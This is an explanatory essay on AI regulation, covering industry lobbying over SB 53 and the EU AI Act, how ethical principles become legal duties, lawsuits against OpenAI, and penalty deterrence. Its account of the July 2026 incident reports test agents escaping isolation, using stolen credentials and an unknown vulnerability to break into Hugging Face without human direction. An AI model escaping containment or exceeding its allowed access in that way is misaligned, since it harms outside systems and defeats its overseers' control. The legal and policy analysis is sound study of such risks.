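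### Experts, evidence and seats on committees

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Fifteen thought companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, for example through funding, and nine control over information. These numbers show which channels the experts found plausible, but not how much any channel changed the rules.

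A company might capture an agency by overwhelming it with technical evidence that officials can't evaluate. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

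Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organization. Trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own research, but 64 percent of what they did cite of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry can capture agencies through comments alone.

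However, the study could have missed some of what it was looking for. Tran and colleagues left out reports attached as supplements, where a company might put hundreds of pages of technical material. They also compared comments of equal length, which hides any advantage from writing more. And they measured what commenters cited, not whether agencies did what the commenters asked. A company whose lobbyists can meet officials in person may not need to cite sources in its comments.

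Companies may have more influence where committees write technical standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the European committee drafting standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies. Civil society had about a tenth of the seats. Companies have the engineers and can pay them to attend years of meetings, so this imbalance could arise without any plan to weaken the rules. But it lets industry decide many details that legislators left open.

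### How SB 53 changed

SB 53 is a good case for the three-part test because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes between an earlier version the committee had passed 10–0 and the September 5, 2025 version that became law.

| | Earlier version | Version that became law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
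| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who could update the definition of a covered developer | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Safety incidents | Some counted without actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries to a state office |
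| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Certain employees only |

The committee's stated reason for these changes was "to address opposition concerns". This is strong evidence for the third part of the test because it comes from the legislature rather than a critic of industry. The list of supporters has more than 50 names, including unions, children's groups and Anthropic. Nine organizations opposed the bill or wanted it amended, and most of the changes favored them.

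The opponents still didn't get everything. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups jointly wrote that even $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents, and no special whistleblower rules for AI, but the bill passed without these. OpenAI had wanted certain other safety agreements to count as compliance. The law lets a state office accept federal rules or guidance instead of its own, but only if they are at least as strict.

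Anthropic liked the final version of SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 required, so complying would take little extra work, and the law would hold its rivals to the same practices.

The first part of the test requires a measure of the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using what the law was meant to achieve. That works for judging an agency, but not for judging a legislature that is still writing the law. For California, the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned in 2024 is a reasonable substitute, although experts can also be wrong about the public interest.

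By that measure, the removal of the audits is the clearest sign of capture. The experts had emphasized independent evaluation, the earlier draft included it, and the legislature took it out to satisfy opponents. The penalty is harder to judge because there is no agreed figure for how large it should have been. On the revenue threshold, the trade groups were closer to the experts than the legislature was. They quoted the report's warning that small companies can build dangerous models and asked for rules based on a model's risk, but the legislature raised the threshold.

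The narrower definition of an incident depended on injury. One that didn't might have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened soon afterward and led OpenAI itself to ask for a stronger law.

In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) described SB 53 as weakened after industry lobbying. That seems right, but this was at most weak regulatory capture, because Californians still have a law that makes the largest developers publish safety rules and follow them, which is better than the voluntary promises it replaced.

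### The veto of SB 1047

SB 53 was already a retreat from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have created a state board for frontier models, required annual audits, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have led to a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offense.

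OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Newsom gave different reasons for the veto, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a "false sense of security", and that the bill applied strict standards even to those models' most basic uses. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

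The governor's first reason fits badly with his decision to sign SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. His other reasons fit better, because SB 53 has much lighter requirements and came after the expert report. Lobbying may have influenced him, but a governor who wanted a modest law and thought SB 1047 went too far would probably have done the same.

The veto also gave industry influence over SB 53 before anyone lobbied on it. The sponsors knew that Newsom had rejected a strong bill, so they had reason to start with a weaker one. Comparing SB 53's drafts would not reveal that concession, because it came before the first draft.

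### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul then negotiated changes with the legislature that cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on unsafe releases.

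Technology companies had opposed the stronger version, but Hochul could also argue that developers should face similar rules in New York and California. If that was her reason, the concessions that opponents won in California helped weaken New York's law. But New York also gained its specialized office, an improvement that was not in the legislature's original bill and may matter more over time than the penalties.

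### The EU's code and timetable

*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cited an OpenAI white paper as a recent example of regulatory capture. The white paper urged European regulators to interpret the rules for high-risk general-purpose systems narrowly. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this was lobbying, because a request supports a claim of capture only if the rules then change against the public interest.

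The second draft of the EU's code of practice, in December 2024, included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers had to assess, but the third, in March 2025, made assessing it optional. That April, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had their own workshops with the drafters while civil society groups had less access. There is a reasonable case for consulting developers separately about how their models work, but not for giving them more say over which risks they must assess.

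The drafters did keep some things that developers disliked, such as outside evaluation, and Meta refused to sign.

Industry had similar partial success in delaying the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The Commission refused. Four months later it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said the technical standards were late, which was true. But it left the duties and timetable for frontier models unchanged. If industry pressure had been the only reason for the delay, developers of frontier models should have got their pause too.

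### Lobbying, better information or conviction

A bill can lose its strongest provisions because lobbyists pressed to remove them, because the lobbyists' objections were correct, or because a legislator or governor never liked the provisions. All three can be true of the same amendment. For example, a governor already doubtful about audits may welcome a trade group's letter that gives respectable reasons to drop them.

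Comparing bills doesn't easily show whether industry opposition weakens them, because the most ambitious bills attract the most opposition and also have the most to cut to win a majority. Heavily opposed bills could therefore be cut back more even if the lobbying changed no votes.

The reasons people gave at the time would be better evidence. If a trade group claimed that audits were impossible and independent auditors agreed, the group probably won the amendment by informing legislators. If its members were already paying for such audits, it probably didn't. Lobbying is also less likely to have changed the position of a legislator who had already criticized audits.

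Later events suggest that industry opposition can delay a rule without permanently stopping it. Illinois enacted an annual audit requirement ten months after California had dropped one, and California then passed its own law on auditors. Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture requires a repeated shift away from the public interest. That shift is visible from 2024 to early 2026, but it then partly reversed.

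### Safeguards against capture

Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard, but current American rules require companies to disclose the wrong information. Federal reports show how much a company spent on lobbying and which bills it lobbied on, but not which words it asked legislators to change. A rule requiring lobbyists to publish their proposed amendments would have made the history of SB 53 much easier to judge.

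Election disclosure also has gaps. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they lobby their former colleagues. Carpenter and Moss mention a member of the Federal Communications Commission who took a senior job at Comcast in 2011 after casting a pivotal vote in decisions that favored the industry. They consider capture plausible in such cases but unproven. American law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year or two, but they can take a company job immediately and advise its lobbyists. In November 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, two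 months after he resigned.

A longer ban on working for developers would close that gap but make testers harder to hire. Few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and many would refuse a government job that kept them out of the industry for years afterward. A safer approach would apply a strict ban to the officials who decide cases or negotiate rules, and a lighter one to technical staff.

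Public-interest groups need funding as well as seats. SB 53, for example, reserves seats for them in a 14-member group that will plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. Three seats go to labor organizations, three to ethicists and consumer or other public-interest advocates, and four to researchers from universities and national laboratories. A levy on developers could pay for the staff that advocates need to read technical proposals.

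Public technical capacity would help most with the attribution problem, because legislators could check an industry claim before acting on it. If Tarn told them it needed 60 days to investigate an incident, government engineers could say whether three days would be enough. CalCompute could support this kind of independent research, but it depends on the legislature for funding, and the law lets the University of California accept private donations for it. If the donations came mainly from AI developers, researchers might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed a donor.

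CAISI's annual budget is about an eighth of what AI super PACs spent on congressional races in this election cycle. Raising CAISI's budget would cost little by industry standards and would be useful even if no company tried to capture a regulator. Even with the strictest disclosure rule, officials can learn who is asking for a change but still need to know whether the request is justified.

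## Turning an ethical standard into a legal duty, and the first court cases

Legislators who resist lobbying still have to write a rule that a court can apply. Few developers would dispute that people must stay in control of AI systems, but no judge could penalize a company for violating that principle, because it doesn't specify who must do what. In 2026 state officials and campaign groups began asking courts to settle such questions, mostly in cases against OpenAI.

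### From a principle to a duty

An ethical principle expresses a value. A technical standard describes a measurable way to respect that value, but by itself it has no legal force. A legal duty requires particular people to behave in a particular way, and a court or agency can enforce it.

| | Example | Who judges compliance | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principle | People must stay in control of AI systems | Anyone | Criticism |
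| Technical standard | A model under test can't reach the internet, and a person can stop it within ten minutes | Engineers or auditors | Perhaps a lost certificate |
| Legal duty | Every large developer must meet that standard and keep proof | A court or agency | An order, a penalty or damages |

To turn the principle into the duty, a legislature has to answer six questions. These are possible answers:

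1. Who must act? Any developer above SB 53's size thresholds.
2. When does the duty apply? Whenever the developer tests a model's ability to hack, even if it never releases the model.
3. What must the developer do? Keep the model off the internet, monitor it, and be able to stop it.
4. By when? The isolation must be in place before the test starts. Staff must stop the model within ten minutes of an alarm and warn any outside victim within 24 hours.
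5. What evidence shows compliance? Logs that the model can't alter, and a dated record of a shutdown drill.
6. Who enforces the duty? The attorney general, who can ask a court for an order or a civil penalty.

Suppose these answers become law, and a model gets onto the internet while Tarn, the invented developer, is testing it. An alarm sounds at 2:05 a.m., and an engineer stops the model at 2:40. Under the principle alone, Tarn could argue that people stayed in control because an engineer stopped the model, while its critics could argue that control ended when the model got out. Under the duty, Tarn has committed two violations, because the model reached the internet and the engineer stopped it 25 minutes late. The logs are enough to prove both violations without defining "control".

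The precise duty also covers less than the principle. If the model had disabled the alarm, the ten-minute limit would never have started. American workplace-safety law addresses this problem by adding a general duty to its detailed standards. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, and the government has to show that a feasible remedy existed. A law on frontier AI could also combine detailed standards with a general duty.

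### Promises and deception law

Existing law can make some voluntary standards binding, so a legislature doesn't have to write the whole duty itself. The quickest route is deception law, which most American states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use against a company that misleads the public. California's version, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state only has to prove that a false statement was likely to deceive people, not that anyone relied on it.

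The FTC used this route for privacy. Companies published privacy policies that no federal statute required, and the agency sued some of those that broke them. A settlement could then turn the promise into an order, with penalties for violating it. Facebook agreed to such an order, which became final in 2012, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay a record penalty for allegedly violating it.

Deception law works best against specific statements of fact. A company can be proved wrong if it says "staff monitor every test around the clock", but "we take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove. Deception law is also of little use against a company that openly admits it takes few precautions.

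### Standards that a statute adopts

A statute can make a private standard binding by naming it. Many American states do this with the National Electrical Code, a set of rules for safe wiring written by a private association. States commonly adopt a particular edition, because a law that automatically adopted every future edition would give a private body part of the legislature's power. The law can then fall behind the standard, which would happen quickly in AI.

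SB 53 avoids that delay by requiring each large developer to follow its own framework, with the drawback that the developer chooses what the framework contains.

A company's violation of a safety statute can also help victims who sue it. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Someone harmed by a frontier model might try to use SB 53 this way, although the developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

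### Industry custom and negligence

Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care, even if they never promised to and no statute names a standard. A victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused harm. Industry practice is evidence of what reasonable care involves. If five of six developers test dangerous models on isolated networks, the sixth will struggle to justify not doing so.

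The reverse argument, that a company was careful enough because its rivals did no more, is weaker. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats were towing coal barges in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the storm warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, writing that there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

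Hand later suggested a test for such precautions in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose an isolated test network would cost Tarn $5 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $400 million accident from 3% to 1%. The network would prevent $8 million of harm a year on average, so Tarn would be negligent without it, even if no other developer had one. If the network reduced the chance by only one percentage point, it would prevent $4 million of harm a year, and Tarn would not be negligent without it. The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well for frontier AI.

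The radio receivers at issue in *The T.J. Hooper* were also simpler than most AI safeguards. They were cheap and known to work, while experts disagree about whether the available methods can control a frontier model. The case therefore helps a victim most when the missing precaution is an ordinary one, such as disconnecting a test from the internet.

Negligence law usually applies only after someone has suffered harm, and California courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. An AI accident that interrupts trade across a region could leave many victims in the same position.

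### Conditions in licenses and contracts

Governments can also impose a duty as a condition of something a company wants. A public hospital could refuse to buy Tarn's model unless Tarn agreed to keep activity logs and let the hospital inspect them. The contract would then bind Tarn to do both, without new legislation. If Tarn sold the model to the federal government and lied about its compliance to get paid, it could also be sued under the False Claims Act.

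OpenAI has already accepted such conditions. It began as a nonprofit, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could review its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions meant to make the company prioritize safety. The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), in which the newsletter Shopifreaks relayed Politico's reporting.

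This gave the state legal power over OpenAI's safety practices before SB 53 took effect. But that power depended on OpenAI needing approval to restructure, which a developer that was never a charity would not need. Similarly, contract conditions bind only companies that want the contract.

### The objection that vague duties are unfair

Companies may object that they can't tell what a duty to use "reasonable" or "appropriate" safeguards requires. The objection is constitutional as well as practical, because American courts can strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that officials can punish whomever they like. The problem is worse in a field without settled methods, because after an accident an official can always think of another test the company could have run.

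One reply is that courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for centuries, to drivers, surgeons and bridge builders. The Supreme Court also tolerates more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because companies can consult lawyers and ask regulators for guidance. A legislature can reduce the unfairness further by having an agency publish examples, or by giving companies time to correct a first violation that did no harm.

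A recent California case tested the objection against a law other than SB 53. Elon Musk's xAI challenged AB 2013, which makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law was too vague and took trade secrets without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It asked the court to block enforcement of the law entirely. California replied that the law gave developers enough guidance about what to disclose and didn't require them to reveal trade secrets, as MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reported.

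In March 2026 the court refused to block the law while the case continued. It found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and by July Bonta was defending the ruling before an appeals court (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The case offers only modest support to laws like SB 53, because the order is preliminary and a disclosure duty is easier to define than a safety duty. It suggests that a developer challenging such a law will need to show the court exactly which words it can't follow.

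The objection is weakest when a company wrote the words. In contract law, a court that can't otherwise resolve an ambiguity will often interpret it against the party that drafted the text. But courts tend to interpret unclear penal laws in favor of the accused. No court has decided which approach applies to a safety framework, which a company writes and the state enforces with penalties. OpenAI's first dispute over SB 53 raised this problem.

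### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first accusation came in February 2026, about a week after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The company's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

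OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in a safety report published with the model. According to its tests and internal experts, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

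Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

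A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant and then whether the model met a condition that nobody could measure directly. SB 53 allows developers to clarify their frameworks, and doing so before the release would have been the easiest way to avoid the dispute.

The September accusation is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its duties under the law. In it, the company committed to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign a risk tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at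 least three violations during the year.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. The company described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices fit legal requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so assessments under it can't fully replace the missing tiers.

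The published reports plainly contain no tiers, but it is less certain that this breaks the law, because OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately. A court would then have to decide whether the framework or SB 53 required the company to publish them. If OpenAI never assigned them, the state would have a much stronger case that the company had failed to follow its own rules.

The attorney general's office could find out which is true, but it has not announced a finding on either accusation. In February it told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Both accusations come from a campaign group and remain unproven, and OpenAI denies them.

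### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without waiting for instructions. They escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 and said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

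*'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face without human direction. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

OpenAI disclosed most of those basic facts itself, so they are not seriously disputed. The legal dispute is about whether the company should have prevented the attack and whether it misled people about its precautions.

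In August OpenAI said it was isolating its tests more strictly, restricting their internet access and spending more computing power on monitoring. California courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later safety changes like these to prove earlier negligence, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them. A plaintiff may still be able to use the changes for a narrower purpose, such as showing that better isolation was feasible if OpenAI denies it.

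### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation of the incident in early September. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court.

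California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal bases in its caption, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law, under which a practice can count as "unlawful" if it violates another statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. But the suit is mainly a test of older, broader laws, and a victory for California wouldn't necessarily establish that OpenAI had broken SB 53.

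The choice of laws makes sense for this incident. SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and its penalty for breaking a framework depends on what the company promised in it. The Unfair Competition Law also covers unfair conduct that no company document mentions.

The deception claim takes the approach the FTC took with privacy policies. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards from the models it was testing and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. If OpenAI made specific assurances and its records contradict them, this may be the easiest part of the case to prove. OpenAI could answer that it described its precautions accurately but they failed.

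A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. The claim lets the state ask a court to remove a continuing danger without proving a broken promise. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts any system connected to the internet at risk. He also cites OpenAI's statement to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure doesn't measure how serious the events were, so it is better evidence of a recurring problem than of the size of the danger.

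Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. California used it against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to an opioid manufacturer in 2021, partly because it thought the legislature should set such policy. California's precedent helps Bonta more, but lead paint was already in people's houses, while much of the harm he fears from AI hasn't happened.

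In the suit, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of its other incidents during the investigation and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If the allegation is true, this is another example of the information gap, even though the state already had legal power to demand records.

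Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) describes the suit as seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's caption lists civil penalties, which punish a violation rather than compensate a victim.

In a statement to the press, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general. The claim of cooperation contradicts Bonta's account of the subpoenas, and a court may have to resolve the dispute.

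The first point resembles the tug owners' defense. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models, so OpenAI may be right that its problem was common. *The T.J. Hooper* was a negligence case and California's suit is not based on negligence, but the earlier case's reasoning would be relevant if a court had to decide whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable. A shared failure could mean that no developer knew how to prevent it, or that all of them had neglected an available precaution. Expert evidence about what stronger isolation would have cost, and whether it would have worked, could help a court decide which.

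Bonta summed up his view of the law at a press conference as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That is still a principle, because "proper" is so vague. If California wins, the judge will have to write an order specific enough for OpenAI to follow, and a settlement would have to be as specific. Either could answer the six questions that turn a principle into a duty, for example by setting a deadline for stopping an escaped agent and requiring OpenAI to keep the logs. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, though other developers would probably study it closely.

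### Other suits in the United States

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, brought a much broader case in the same court. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. The groups are suing as organizations, not on behalf of a class of users. They want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

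Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings as evidence against them. Its evidence includes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements could help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they don't show that any particular test was unlawful. Companies might also give fewer candid warnings if courts punished them for doing so.

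The groups face two obstacles that Bonta doesn't. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. California's supreme court ruled in 2023, however, that an organization can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted resources to respond to the conduct. Judges can also decline to issue orders that would draw them into complex economic policy. Halting the work of five leading developers would be a far larger step than ordering one of them to isolate its tests, so this suit seems less likely to succeed in full.

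Other states are suing over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued first, in June 2026, on ten counts that include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Florida's case tests the negligence route more directly than California's does, because Florida seeks a judgment that OpenAI breached a duty of care to the state's consumers, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* explains.

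Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. According to Boone's summary, the states allege that OpenAI harmed children and deceived adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

These cases involve a product on sale and identifiable victims, so older consumer law fits them better than it would fit a laboratory accident. The states would still have trouble proving causation, since a vulnerable person's decision usually has more than one cause. The cases could establish how much care a developer owes its users without settling what it owes to strangers whose computers a model attacks during testing.

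### The European inquiries

European officials have a statute written for general-purpose AI, but it may not cover the July incident. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Neither report mentions a finding that a company broke the law.

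Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts this kind of testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company releases a model, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. Legislators had a good reason for the exclusion, since a researcher shouldn't need to meet every duty of a commercial supplier to try out an idea.

The Commission could make two replies based on the Act's text. First, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into another company's servers are operating outside the laboratory. OpenAI could answer that it never intended a real-world test. Second, the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from developing those models, as well as from releasing or using them. On that reading, a company that already sells such models in Europe would have to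 control the dangers of its development work. The company could respond that the duty applies separately to each model and begins only when that model goes on the market.

The companies' argument fits the wording of the exclusion better, but the Commission's fits the purpose of the Act, because a model can attack someone else's computers before anyone can buy it. If the exclusion covers accidental escapes, the EU will need to amend the Act to regulate them. The amendment could keep the exclusion for ordinary research but end it when a model under test gets access to systems outside the developer's control.

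## Penalties large and likely enough to matter

A developer can lose in court and still profit if breaking the law earned it more than the penalty cost. The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats an offender as someone who weighs gains against risks. In this model, if a company gains *G* from a breach and has a probability *p* of paying a fine *F*, the fine deters it when *p* × *F* is at least *G*.

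Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, has annual turnover of $30 billion and would gain $50 million by skipping its outside tests and releasing a model early. If the fine is $1 million, Tarn keeps $49 million even if it is certain to pay. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $900 million, so Tarn would do better to run the tests if its chance of paying was more than 50/900, or about 5.6%.

A court could also make Tarn give up the $50 million it gained by skipping the tests, but only if the state caught it. With a $1 million fine on top, Tarn would have to pay $51 million if caught, so skipping the tests would still be profitable on average unless the chance of punishment was above 98%.

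For Tarn to be fined, someone has to notice the breach, the state has to prove it, and the penalty has to survive an appeal. If the chances of these are 20%, 50% and 60%, *p* is 6%, which is barely enough for the $900 million fine to deter Tarn. If the chance of detection drops to 15%, *p* is 4.5% and skipping the tests becomes more profitable for Tarn.

The gain can also be much larger. If an early release would win Tarn a market worth $2 billion, a $900 million fine wouldn't deter it even if the fine were certain.

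### The maximum fines compared

American state laws set their maximum civil penalties in dollars. New York's maximum triples after the first violation, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. The Illinois General Assembly chose the same limits and added a penalty of $1,000 a day for a company that runs a large frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The European Commission's *Article 101* ties the EU's maximum fine to the size of the company.

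| | Maximum | Who imposes it | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | A court, if the attorney general sues | January 1, 2026 |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | A court, if the attorney general sues | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure | A court, if the attorney general sues; the state emergency agency for the daily penalty | January 1, 2027 for disclosures; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
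| European Union | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, cut or raise it | August 2, 2026 |

In the example, Tarn takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes, so even the $10 million maximum in an earlier draft of California's law would have been too small to deter it. By contrast, Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

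These are only maximums. In California the amount depends on how severe the violation was, and in the EU the Commission must consider its nature, gravity and duration. The Commission also has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a company up to the same maximum for withholding documents, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. If the fine for obstruction were small and the fine for the breach large, a company would have good reason to obstruct.

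### How many violations?

The American limits apply to each violation, so the count can matter more than the limit. If Tarn releases one untested model, a court might find a single violation of its framework. If the court instead counted each of the 60 days the model was on sale as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $60 million, more than Tarn gained. That would deter Tarn if punishment were nearly certain. With a 10% chance of punishment, the state would need 500 violations to deter it.

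A case against Meta shows how much a penalty can depend on the way violations are counted. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about the risks its platforms posed to children. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per violation, but the jury counted 75,000 violations, for a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The state had wanted to count each of Meta's 208,000 monthly teenage users there once under each of two legal provisions, for a total of about $2 billion. The jury instead counted 37,500 violations under each provision, which one juror said was the panel's estimate of how many teenagers might have been affected, Quartz reported. Meta said it would appeal.

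The penalty in California's case against OpenAI could similarly depend on the number of violations, because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication.

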